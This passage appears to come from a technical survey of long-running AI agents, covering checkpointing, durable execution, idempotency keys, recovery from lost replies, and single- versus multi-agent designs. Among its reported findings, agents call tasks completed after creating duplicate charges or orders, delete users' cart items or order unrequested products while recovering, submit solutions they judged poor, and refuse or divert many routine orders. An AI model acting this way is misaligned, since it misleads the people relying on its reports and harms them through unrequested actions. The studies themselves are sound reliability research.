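This is Young's rule, which John Young published in 1974 for long computing jobs. If a save takes three minutes and interruptions come every 10 hours, the best interval is √(2 × 0.05 × 10) = 1 hour. The 30-hour job then takes about 33 hours. Saving every half hour or every two hours would take about 34 hours, so the interval doesn't have to be exact. If a save takes ten seconds, as a Git commit might, the best interval is about 14 minutes. At one minute per step, saving after every module would be close to that.

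The earlier formula for how often to check an agent's output is nearly the same, but without the factor of 2. A crash is usually obvious at once, so on average the agent loses half an interval of work. A wrong decision stays hidden until the next check, so the agent has to redo the whole interval.

Young's rule assumes that interruptions are random, but some are not. If a login expires every eight hours and each expiry restarts a 30-hour job from the beginning, the job never finishes. Restarting also doesn't help if the same interruption recurs at the same point. If a test suite takes 12 minutes and the limit is 10, the agent will time out every time, however many times it returns to its last checkpoint.

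The rule also covers only interruptions that the harness detects, not wrong decisions that go unnoticed. If module 7 is broken and no check has caught it, restoring any later checkpoint also restores the broken module. Keeping older checkpoints helps only if someone can tell which ones came before the mistake.

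## Resuming interrupted work without repeating actions

Restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's files and history, but it doesn't cancel an order the agent placed after the save. The restored history doesn't include that order, so the agent may well place it again. To resume safely, the harness needs a record of every step that affected external systems and a way to handle any step that was in progress when the run stopped.

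### Replaying a run from its log

In durable execution, the runtime (the software that runs the agent program) writes the result of each outside step to a log. After a crash, it restarts the program from the beginning. When the program reaches a step whose result is in the log, the runtime returns that result instead of repeating the step. The program soon reaches the first unfinished step and continues from there.

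Suppose the server of the stock-ordering agent in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* crashes just after a manager has approved the price:

| Step | First run | Run after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model which suppliers to contact | Calls the model, logs the reply | Reads the reply from the log |
| Get quotes | Contacts the suppliers, logs the quotes | Reads the quotes from the log |
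| Ask the model to choose a supplier | Calls the model, logs "supplier B" | Reads "supplier B" from the log |
| Get the manager's approval | Waits two days, logs the approval | Reads the approval from the log |
| Place the order | Crashes before starting | Places the order |

This works only if the program makes the same decisions whenever it gets the same logged results. Ordinary code can do that, but a model can't. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that rounding differences in the hardware can lead to different tokens even at temperature 0. If the runtime called the model again, the model might choose supplier A this time. The next log entry would still be the manager's approval of supplier B's price, so the program would place an order that nobody had approved.

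The runtime therefore has to log the model's replies like any other outside result. The software company Airbyte relays a similar example from the engineer Jack Vanlightly, in which a repeated run reads a value that has changed since the first run and takes a different branch, which charges the customer a second time. Logging also avoids paying for the same model calls twice. It preserves the model's wrong decisions too, so it doesn't replace checks.

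Abnormal, a security company, describes why it adopted this design for an agent that investigates suspicious emails. Its earlier system used a message queue in which each message represented one complete run of the agent. If a run failed at its last step, the queue delivered the message again and the agent started over. That was acceptable when a run took only a few calls. As the agent began to make many more, each restart repeated a larger amount of expensive work, and every product team had to write its own recovery code.

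The company moved to Temporal, a durable execution system that saves the result of each model request and tool call. Each step can also have its own retry rule. The agent might wait longer before calling a rate-limited service, or carry on without a less important source of evidence. If it can't get essential evidence, it may have to withhold its verdict. This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence of how such a system works than of how much it helps.

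Many agent frameworks (libraries of ready-made parts for harnesses) can save and restore a run without reliably preventing it from repeating finished actions. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five of them with fixed programs that made no model calls, and no two behaved alike. LangGraph did not repeat finished work after a pause for human input, but did after Khan killed the process. CrewAI repeated completed actions even though its documentation said it wouldn't.

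Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action, although a person had approved it only once. Restate's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* adds that saving the agent loop isn't enough if the surrounding program also writes to databases or sends emails. Restate sells durable execution software, but Khan's results support its point that developers should test what a framework does after a crash before relying on it.

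### When the reply to an order is lost

Suppose the stock-ordering agent orders 500 bearings. The supplier accepts the order, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The log has no result for this step, so the runtime repeats it, and the supplier ships 1,000.

This results from at-least-once execution. The runtime repeats a step until it has a result, so the step happens, but possibly more than once. A runtime that never repeated a step would avoid the second order, but might leave the factory with no bearings. Better logging can't remove this problem, because the order and the log are in different systems and a crash can always happen between the two updates.

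The harness can at least log the attempt before sending anything. If the log contains no attempt after a crash, the order wasn't sent. If it contains an attempt without a result, the order may or may not have gone through, as after a timeout. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that records the outcome as unknown in this case. The system in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) stops by default when it finds such an attempt, and an operator has to decide what to do.

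Stopping is unnecessary if the action is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a reorder level to 500 is idempotent, but ordering 500 bearings isn't. In *Coordinated Progress*, Vanlightly gives idempotency and a durable log as the two main ways to make interrupted work safe to continue. An order needs both, because the log can't show whether the order went through if the reply is lost.

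A supplier can make an order safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the harness sends with the order. The supplier stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the supplier returns the stored result instead of creating another order.

The key prevents duplicate orders only while the supplier stores it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sets a default of 24 hours, so a harness that went down on Friday and retried on Monday would order twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, action type, request contents and current time period. Including the time period lets the agent place an identical order next month, but a retry just after a period ends would get a new key.

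If the service doesn't accept keys, the harness can query it to check whether the action already went through. For a pull request (a code change submitted for review), lecture slides from UT Austin suggest putting a searchable marker and the code version's identifier in the description. In the forty-module job, segment 10 could put the job's number in the description and search for it before submitting again. The slides also recommend saving a receipt for every completed action and stopping if the state of outside systems doesn't match the plan.

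Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these precautions by crashing a harness at chosen points and repeating requests. A harness with an action log, request keys and a way to query the outside system repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler harnesses repeated 117. When Xu turned off only the queries, the harness still repeated no actions, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it couldn't tell whether the action had taken place. It reported these actions as ambiguous, though resending each request with its key might have settled the question if the service returned the stored result.

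The full harness processed actions at about a seventh of the simplest harness's rate. The relative slowdown would probably be smaller in live use, because Xu used recorded model replies, and a live model call usually takes much longer than writing to a log.

### Why checking first isn't enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports the largest experiment on duplicate actions, with 25,930 runs of nine models in a simulated company. The company had six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and the agents had tasks such as charging several customers and notifying the finance team. The simulation injected faults when a request reached a service, and a separate ledger recorded every action that took effect.

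The first column below shows how often four of the models duplicated an action when only billing and one social network accepted keys. For the second column, Li let every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accept a key.

| What went wrong | Duplicates, few services accept keys | Duplicates, keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
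| Half of a batch succeeded, then the request timed out | 25% | 0% |
| The request timed out but took effect 90 seconds later | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When a reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, generally checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then both requests took effect. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

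Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an order times out and the agent can't find it in the supplier's system. The order may never have arrived, or it may still take effect later, and until it does, checks can't distinguish the two cases. An agent that always gets the job done must eventually resend the order in case the original never arrived. If the original then takes effect, the supplier has two orders.

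The agent can avoid this problem if it knows the longest time a request can take. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, in an average of 1.5 minutes.

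Idempotency keys prevented duplicates whenever the agent used the same key for both attempts. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry. Some, for example, added "-retry1" to the old key, which made the retry look like a new request. A harness can prevent both mistakes by assigning one key to each intended action and replacing any key the model supplies.

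The harness can also make things worse. When Li added the automatic retries that many client libraries make before the model receives an error, the share of runs that did every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In another test, the model was told that the harness would check before repeating any action. GPT-6 Sol then asked the simulated human operator for help less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect those requests either.

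Agents were more careful when they could not look up an action's result. Without a lookup, the strongest models asked the operator in 87% of runs where a fault left an action partly or fully carried out, and they duplicated fewer actions than they did with one. A lookup that can miss a pending request may therefore be worse than having no lookup.

Li caused every fault deliberately, and the result depends heavily on how many services accept keys, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. The agents also had an explicit instruction to do everything exactly once. Removing it raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that an immediate check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models. Users may not hear about duplicates, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the main experiment's runs that produced one.

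### *UndoBench*

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured recovery separately from ordinary ability by running each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the faulty run, the outside service completed the action but the confirmation never arrived. The main study had 2,880 of these pairs across 12 workflows, such as subscription renewals, wire transfers and database changes.

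The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they had completed the normal run, they also completed its faulty counterpart only 46.7% of the time. Sah and colleagues compared three ways of recovering:

| Recovery method | Success with a fault, if the normal run succeeded | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with a request key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
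| Retry with a log on the agent's side | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The small average improvement from keys mostly reflects which services Sah and colleagues included. Only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised keys, and in those three every run recovered without a duplicate. In five other workflows, where nothing prevented a repeat, every run with a key still produced a duplicate. The log on the agent's side hardly helped because the agent couldn't query the service to find out whether the action had taken effect.

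The main study used small Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current agents. The smaller one recovered slightly more often, though the difference could easily be chance. Sah and colleagues report the same gap between ordinary success and recovery in commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. A stronger model can't help much if the harness retries before the model can check.

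They also tested faults at other points. A retry was harmless if the fault came before the service had changed anything. But all three methods did very badly when it came halfway through an action with several parts, because the agent can't tell from a single key for each call which parts are complete.

### When the model rewrites the request

Traditional recovery software relies on a retry being identical to the original request. An agent's retry is identical if the harness resends the request from its log, but not necessarily if the harness returns to a checkpoint from before the model wrote the request, or passes an error back to the model and has it try again.

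Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. After the agent made a transfer, they restored the agent to an earlier checkpoint. In all ten trials, it made the transfer again with a new reference, and the bank accepted the duplicate. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The trials used Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, but a stronger model with no memory of the transfer would have no obvious reason to choose the same reference.

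A model may not use the right key even when it is in the model's context. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to decide what to do after a timeout, with the original key and an extra one in its context. It reused the original in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the extra key was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly all 40 times.

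A harness could ignore the model's choice and compute the key from the contents of the request. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined how well that would work on recorded runs with naturally occurring errors. The agents wrote short programs that carried out several actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, saving an address and placing an order. If a program failed at the third action, the first two had already taken effect, but the agent usually rewrote the program and repeated them.

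From a random sample, Trofimov and Novikov identified 143 such failures whose consequences they could determine. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of them, and none of that harm was repaired by the end of the run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a harm rate of about 25%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an action. In the others, the agent deleted something that belonged to the user or did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product the user hadn't requested.

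Keys based on the contents would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but they would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases. For example, after a rejected order and an emptied cart, the agent has to add the same product again, and a harness that treated this as a duplicate would block it. These keys also can't stop an agent from ordering the wrong product for the first time.

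Most of the sample comes from older models and one small open-weight model, and nearly all the confirmed cases involve online shopping, so 25% may be far from the rate for current agents. However, the conflict between blocking duplicates and allowing legitimate repeats doesn't depend on the model. The text of a request doesn't always show the harness whether the agent intends to repeat an action.

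### Changes during a long wait

A correct log can also be out of date. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash lists changes in the outside world and in the agent's own code among the problems that durable execution doesn't solve and the harness must be designed to handle.

If the manager takes two days to approve the price, the supplier may have raised it in the meantime, but replay will still return the old quote from the log. The harness should therefore store the approved price and quantity with the approval, and compare them with the supplier's current offer just before it orders. If the price has gone up, it should request approval again. The forty-module job has the same problem if another developer changes module 12 while segment 10 waits for permission to submit, because the logged test results no longer apply to the code the agent is about to submit.

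The harness may also change during a run. On Cloudflare's platform, a new deployment can stop an agent at any moment, according to *Long-running Agents*. Saved data survives, but variables in memory, timers and open network requests don't. Suppose the new version adds a budget check before the model chooses a supplier. When the program replays an old log, it reaches the budget check, but the next entry is the model's choice of supplier B. A runtime that compares each step with its log entry will stop with an error, and one that doesn't may treat the choice of supplier as the result of the budget check. Letting runs that have already started finish on the old version is safer.

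### Offsetting a completed action

Sometimes the agent can't finish a job it has partly carried out. Engineers handle this with compensating actions, which offset earlier ones. In the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, a long job is split into steps, each with its own compensating action. If the fifth step fails permanently, the program compensates for the fourth, then the third, and so on back to the first.

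A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) applies this to agents. The harness records each completed action with the action that would offset it. When a step fails, the harness can retry it or carry out the offsetting actions in reverse order. The offsetting actions must also be idempotent, because the harness can crash while carrying them out. If it loses the reply to a refund request and retries, the customer shouldn't get the money twice.

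Compensation doesn't always restore the original situation. A company can refund a double charge, but the customer may already have gone overdrawn. Li counts such a charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Sah and colleagues classify actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible, since a correction doesn't make anyone forget the first message. Leaking a password is also irreversible, even though the owner can change it, and so is deleting data that has no backup.

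The harness must also check which actions took effect before it offsets any of them. Cancelling an order that the supplier never received may only cause a harmless error, but a broader clean-up can do damage. In three of Trofimov and Novikov's cases, the agent emptied a shopping cart that already contained the user's own items. Developers should therefore write the offsetting actions in advance and limit them to things the job created, instead of letting the model improvise.

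*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It is often easier to have the agent finish with something a person can discard. The publishing company Inkitt does this with a coding agent for small, low-risk changes, according to InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026). The system saves its progress, limits retries and ends with a draft pull request, which a person must approve before the change becomes part of the program. If a crash produces two drafts, a reviewer can close one.

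## When dividing a task makes the result worse

The way a job is divided can make it go badly even when checks, handover notes and logs all work as intended. Some tasks can't be split into pieces at all. Others can, but coordinating the pieces takes more effort than it saves, or the agents working on them make incompatible choices.

### Tasks that resist division

When METR measures how long a task agents can complete, it counts only work that can't be trivially split. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task. Searching a text of ten million words for a few facts isn't a long task either, since many agents could each read a part. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

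The forty-module job contains both kinds of work. Suppose modules 14 and 27 use the old library only to write log messages. An agent can convert either one without reading the other, and the order doesn't matter.

Dividing the final debugging between agents can make the result worse. Suppose the full test suite shows a daily sales total that is $30 too high. The agent finds that module 12 assigns some late-evening sales to the wrong day, and fixes it. The total is now $50 too low, because module 31 contains an old adjustment that had partly cancelled the error. The agent that made the first fix will probably look for such an adjustment. An agent that starts fresh with only the code and the failing test may well undo the fix, since that brings the total closer to the right value.

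A handover note could prevent this by explaining the first fix, but debugging produces many such findings, and any of them could be missing from the note.

### Correct work on a wrong plan

Someone also has to decide how to divide the task, often before anyone knows it well. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) measured how much this decision matters for answering questions. A main agent broke each question into sub-questions. Sub-agents then searched a copy of Wikipedia, each starting with only its own sub-question in its context. A separate model, always Qwen3-32B, wrote the final answer from their reports.

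The researchers then changed the size of one model at a time and scored the answers to 3,869 questions by exact match with the reference answers. With the smallest searcher and an equally small planner, each with 1.7 billion parameters, the score was 27.9%. Replacing the planner with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the score to 39.2%. Replacing the searcher with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as well raised it only to 41.8%.

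One task was to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The large planner had the small searcher look up his father and then his father's mother, and both results were correct. The small planner instead had it look up Montgomerie's mother, Anne Livingstone, and then her parents. Those results were also correct, but the system gave the wrong woman as its answer.

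The same thing could happen in the forty-module job if the planner lists forty source files but misses a start-up script that also calls the old library. All forty conversions could pass their checks, and the program would still fail to start once someone removed the library.

The planner in this experiment also read the reports and decided when to stop, so the 11-point gain doesn't come from the initial division alone. Another caveat is that the searchers' job was easy. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, reached the opposite conclusion for agents that click through live websites, where the main bottleneck was carrying out individual actions. Planning probably matters most when the subtasks are easy once they are defined correctly.

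Plans can also contain too many pieces. On the 104 web tasks that Aghzal and colleagues used, human plans had an average of 3.0 subgoals, while GPT-5 nano's natural-language plans had 5.5. The model left out only about 4% of the human steps, but it split 30% of them into smaller ones, and 29% of its steps matched nothing in the human plan. Carrying out the model's plans took an average of 11.9 actions, compared with 7.1 for the human plans. Letting the agent revise its plan once after exploring the site substantially improved its success rate.

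Agents don't always revise a plan when they should. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

### Costs at the boundary

Even a good division can lose knowledge at the handover. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this in terms of information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context of a single agent, and *M* a message that an agent writes from *C*. Then

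*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. An agent with the full context could always write the message itself and then do whatever its recipient would have done. In the best case, it therefore performs at least as well as the recipient.

This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela point out that a good message may work better than a long history if the history makes relevant facts hard for the model to use. The inequality also applies only if everything in the message was already in the single agent's context, so it doesn't cover a sub-agent that adds information by reading new files.

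*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) shows how large the loss can be in a customer-service system. A planning agent ordered changes to a database and a database agent carried them out, but only the database agent had the descriptions of the available tools, which a single agent would have had from the start. The database agent carried out 25% of 2,744 orders exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that didn't exist, 19% used the wrong names for a tool's inputs, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. In a small trial where the planner could also see the tool descriptions, 13 of 18 orders went through as written.

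Agents that can't see each other's work may also make incompatible choices. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines two sub-agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other makes a bird in a different style, and a third agent has to combine them. In the forty-module job, this could cause faults like the earlier mismatch between seconds and milliseconds. When segments run in sequence, the later agent can at least read the earlier one's code, but agents working at the same time can't.

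Dividing a task among several agents can also use more tokens. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a system often has to repeat information because sub-agents don't see the main context. Running fresh segments in sequence saved tokens in the earlier estimates, but Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that systems with several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because of messages, summaries and duplicated context.

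Per-agent averages can hide this increase. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, on application-building tasks, tokens per agent fell as the number of agents grew to about eight, then rose. But if eight agents each use half as many tokens as one agent working alone, the job still uses four times as many tokens in total.

Someone also has to build and maintain the divided system. The essay *Transposing the Agent Loop* (2026) argues for making each agent run as short as possible, but acknowledges that this requires an explicit model of the project, software to coordinate the runs, and a robust check for each task. It also warns that insights from one run may not reach the others, and that the technique is needless overhead for a simple task that fits comfortably in one context.

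Good checks also take work to write. Anthropic found that checking agents often approve a result after only one or two tests pass. It recommends telling them to run the complete test suite and to try inputs that should fail.

### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

In a post on 12 June 2025, Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that developers should by default rule out designs in which agents don't share their full histories. He wrote that every action contains implicit decisions, and that agents that can't see those decisions will make conflicting ones. He recommended a single continuous agent, with a separate model to compress the history if the task gets too long. He based his argument on the company's experience and gave no measurements.

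The next day, Anthropic published an apparently opposite result in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). On an internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents searching in parallel, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. For example, the multi-agent system found the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

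Anthropic did not give its single-agent and multi-agent systems equal compute. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a web-research test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show that dividing a task would help if compute were equal.

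The two companies also disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic described most coding as a poor fit for multi-agent systems because it offers fewer parallel tasks than research. It also found that vague instructions led to the problems Yan described. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, and two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Yan accepted sub-agents that only answer questions.

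Both positions have since changed. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) wrote that Cognition now uses several agents successfully, mostly when one agent does all the writing and the others advise or review. Devin's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each code change Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which is an exception to Yan's 2025 rule. Yan again gives no comparison figures, so the evidence is still only a report from practice.

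Devin can also start child agents for larger jobs. Yan says the managing agent tends to give overly detailed instructions about code it has little context on, and writes them as if the child agents shared its context, which they don't. Passing one child agent's findings to the others also took dedicated work.

Anthropic now advises developers to start with a single agent. It says some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then got equally good results by improving one agent's instructions. In one of its experiments, agents with separate roles as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it requires, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests.

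Anthropic said in 2025 that parallel work had cut research time by up to 90%, but that figure compares running sub-agents and their searches in parallel with running them one after another. A single agent that does less work in total can still finish sooner, and Anthropic's later guide says multi-agent systems often take longer overall than single agents.

### Parallel agents on the same tasks

The largest comparison, led by researchers at Google, is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and design, and compares a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In one, agents worked independently and the system simply joined their outputs. In the other three, agents reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both.

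The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent's average score.

| Task set | Single agent | Best divided design | Worst divided design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software problems | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

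In the financial tasks, separate agents could examine news, company filings and operations, and a coordinator combined the findings. The Minecraft tasks required a short sequence of actions that depended on each other. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The divided system used up its budget on messages, because it had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see. The small loss on software problems is less informative, because each model attempted only 20 tasks per design. The gap between the single agent and the best divided design is about two attempts in 160.

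The study is often useful as a warning about errors, but its best-known figures are easy to misread. It reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They can't be ratios of failure rates, since the single agent already failed 53% of the time on average. The divided designs failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success once they accounted for other measures of coordination.

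Kim and colleagues tried to equalise compute by matching the maximum total number of iterations, but this matched it only loosely. They estimated the divided designs' token budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's for the same performance, and Yang and Shi note that the designs with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. The losses from dividing a task are therefore hard to attribute to too little compute, but the gains might come partly from having more.

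Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested much newer models on building whole programs. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks and scored the results with tests that the agent couldn't see. They repeated one benchmark with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The main agent could choose to start up to 20 sub-agents. Allowing sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

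Gains were much larger on some hard tasks, but they didn't always depend on dividing the work. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a database tool and could compare its version with the original program. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with sub-agents. With a short added instruction to examine the original program thoroughly first, the single agent passed 75% at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and sub-agents added only two percentage points.

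Lyu and colleagues also ran three hard tasks on budgets of up to 20 hours. The divided system eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, except when its code broke. Its advantage was clearest on a program that displays differences between files, where the single agent had put nearly all the code in one file. When the single agent had split its code into modules, the divided system did only slightly better, or did worse. They chose these tasks because a single agent had passed only about half the tests, so the tasks aren't typical.

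Cai and colleagues found that dividing Wikipedia searches raised exact-match scores for each of six models, by 4.5 to 8.6 points, with the smallest gain for the strongest model. They limited the number of search rounds but didn't hold token use equal between the single agents and the divided system. The single agents also apparently wrote their own answers, while Qwen3-32B wrote them for the divided system, which may have helped the smaller models. That difference doesn't explain the 5.5-point gain when Qwen3-32B filled every role.

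Tran and Kiela did hold the number of reasoning tokens equal, and found that dividing the task among parallel agents made the results worse. On questions that require several linked facts, with 500 reasoning tokens per question, a single agent averaged 39.0% correct, while agents that answered sub-questions in parallel averaged 34.2%. These models had no search results filling their contexts, which may explain much of the difference from Cai and colleagues' result.

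METR's harness comparison is less direct evidence, because it didn't require the task to be divided. With GPT-5, METR compared Codex's simple loop with Triframe, in which parallel agents propose each action and others rate the proposals. With Claude Opus 4.5, it compared another simple loop with Claude Code, which can start sub-agents but doesn't have to. For each model, both harnesses had the same token budget. Neither difference in time horizon was statistically significant, and quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its result.

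### Work passed on in sequence

Tran and Kiela also tested a chain in which each agent reasoned about one step and passed its result to the next. At 500 tokens, the chain averaged 37.6%, only slightly below the single agent and better than parallel division. At 100 tokens, the chain scored 36.4% and the single agent 29.0%, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning in either design. At the larger budgets, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

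These budgets were not always equal in practice. Gemini 2.5 models tended to stop reasoning well before their limit, and a chain of several calls produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal budget. This difference may explain why, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chain scored 66% on one set of questions and the single agent scored 60%.

Yang and Shi's customer-service agents took turns instead of working in parallel. One spoke to a simulated customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, the researchers compared this arrangement with a single agent running the same model. The divided system did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service that passed their basic checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in their main analysis, it scored an average of 28 percentage points lower.

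The divided system's budget let it write four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation, not counting the text it read. It still ran out in 15% to 68% of conversations, depending on the combination. In three combinations run without the limit, the divided system at best matched the single agent, with 5.5 times the typical token use. Much of the loss may come from the planner's lack of tool descriptions, so these results are weak evidence of how a better-informed planner would perform. In one combination, the divided system led by 10 points when a different model played the customer.

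In Lyu and colleagues' program-building tests, a series of fresh sessions did better than one long conversation. The researchers continued a single agent's code either in the same conversation or in a series of sessions that each started with an empty conversation. Early progress was faster with fresh sessions on all three tasks, for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the file-comparison program, GPT-6.1 Sol also finished with a clearly higher score when it used fresh sessions. In the continuing conversations, the agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

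This is the closest test of short segments against a long session on large coding jobs. Its results favour fresh starts, but the agents could inspect working code and compare it with the original program. Earlier experiments under less helpful conditions had mixed results. Mittal's models did worse when they saw only a carried-over state, and Santos's tax calculations were best with a moderate number of workers.

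### Conditions that favoured each design

Dividing a task helped most when the pieces depended little on each other and each involved a lot of reading. In the financial analysis and the Wikipedia searches, agents could gather facts separately and one agent or model could combine them. Division did the most harm when each action depended on the result of the last, as in the Minecraft tasks, or when one agent gave orders without knowing what the other could do.

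A weak single agent also left more room for improvement. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that the gains shrank with newer models, and Cai and colleagues found a smaller gain for their strongest model. But the 45% threshold isn't reliable. In Yang and Shi's test, division lowered the score by 13 and 22 points in two combinations where the single agent was clearly below 45%.

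Most of the gains from parallel agents came with extra compute. When cost or the amount of reasoning was equal, a single agent usually did as well or better. The main exception was the very long coding runs, where a single agent had stopped making much progress. In those runs, a fresh context and a better division of the code both seemed to help.

Anthropic advises against separating planning, implementation and testing of the same feature, because these steps share too much context. Lyu and colleagues' fresh sessions are consistent with this advice, because each session could edit and test the whole program, and the code contained most of the information the next one needed.

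For the forty-module job, this suggests having one agent convert a few representative modules and write the shared date functions first. Separate segments could then convert the modules that depend on little else, in parallel if speed is worth the extra tokens. Closely connected modules should stay in the same segment. The final debugging should probably happen in one session, with a fresh start if the agent keeps changing the same code without getting more tests to pass.

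## How well agents work over hours and days

Agents now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person two working days, but they still fail many that would take an hour. Published estimates of how long a task they can handle range from a few minutes to more than 16 hours. Much of this variation comes from how researchers choose tasks, estimate the time a human would need, and define success.

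### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To measure how long its tasks take humans, METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt them as fast as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

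An agent then attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the scores. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve gives a chance of success of

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

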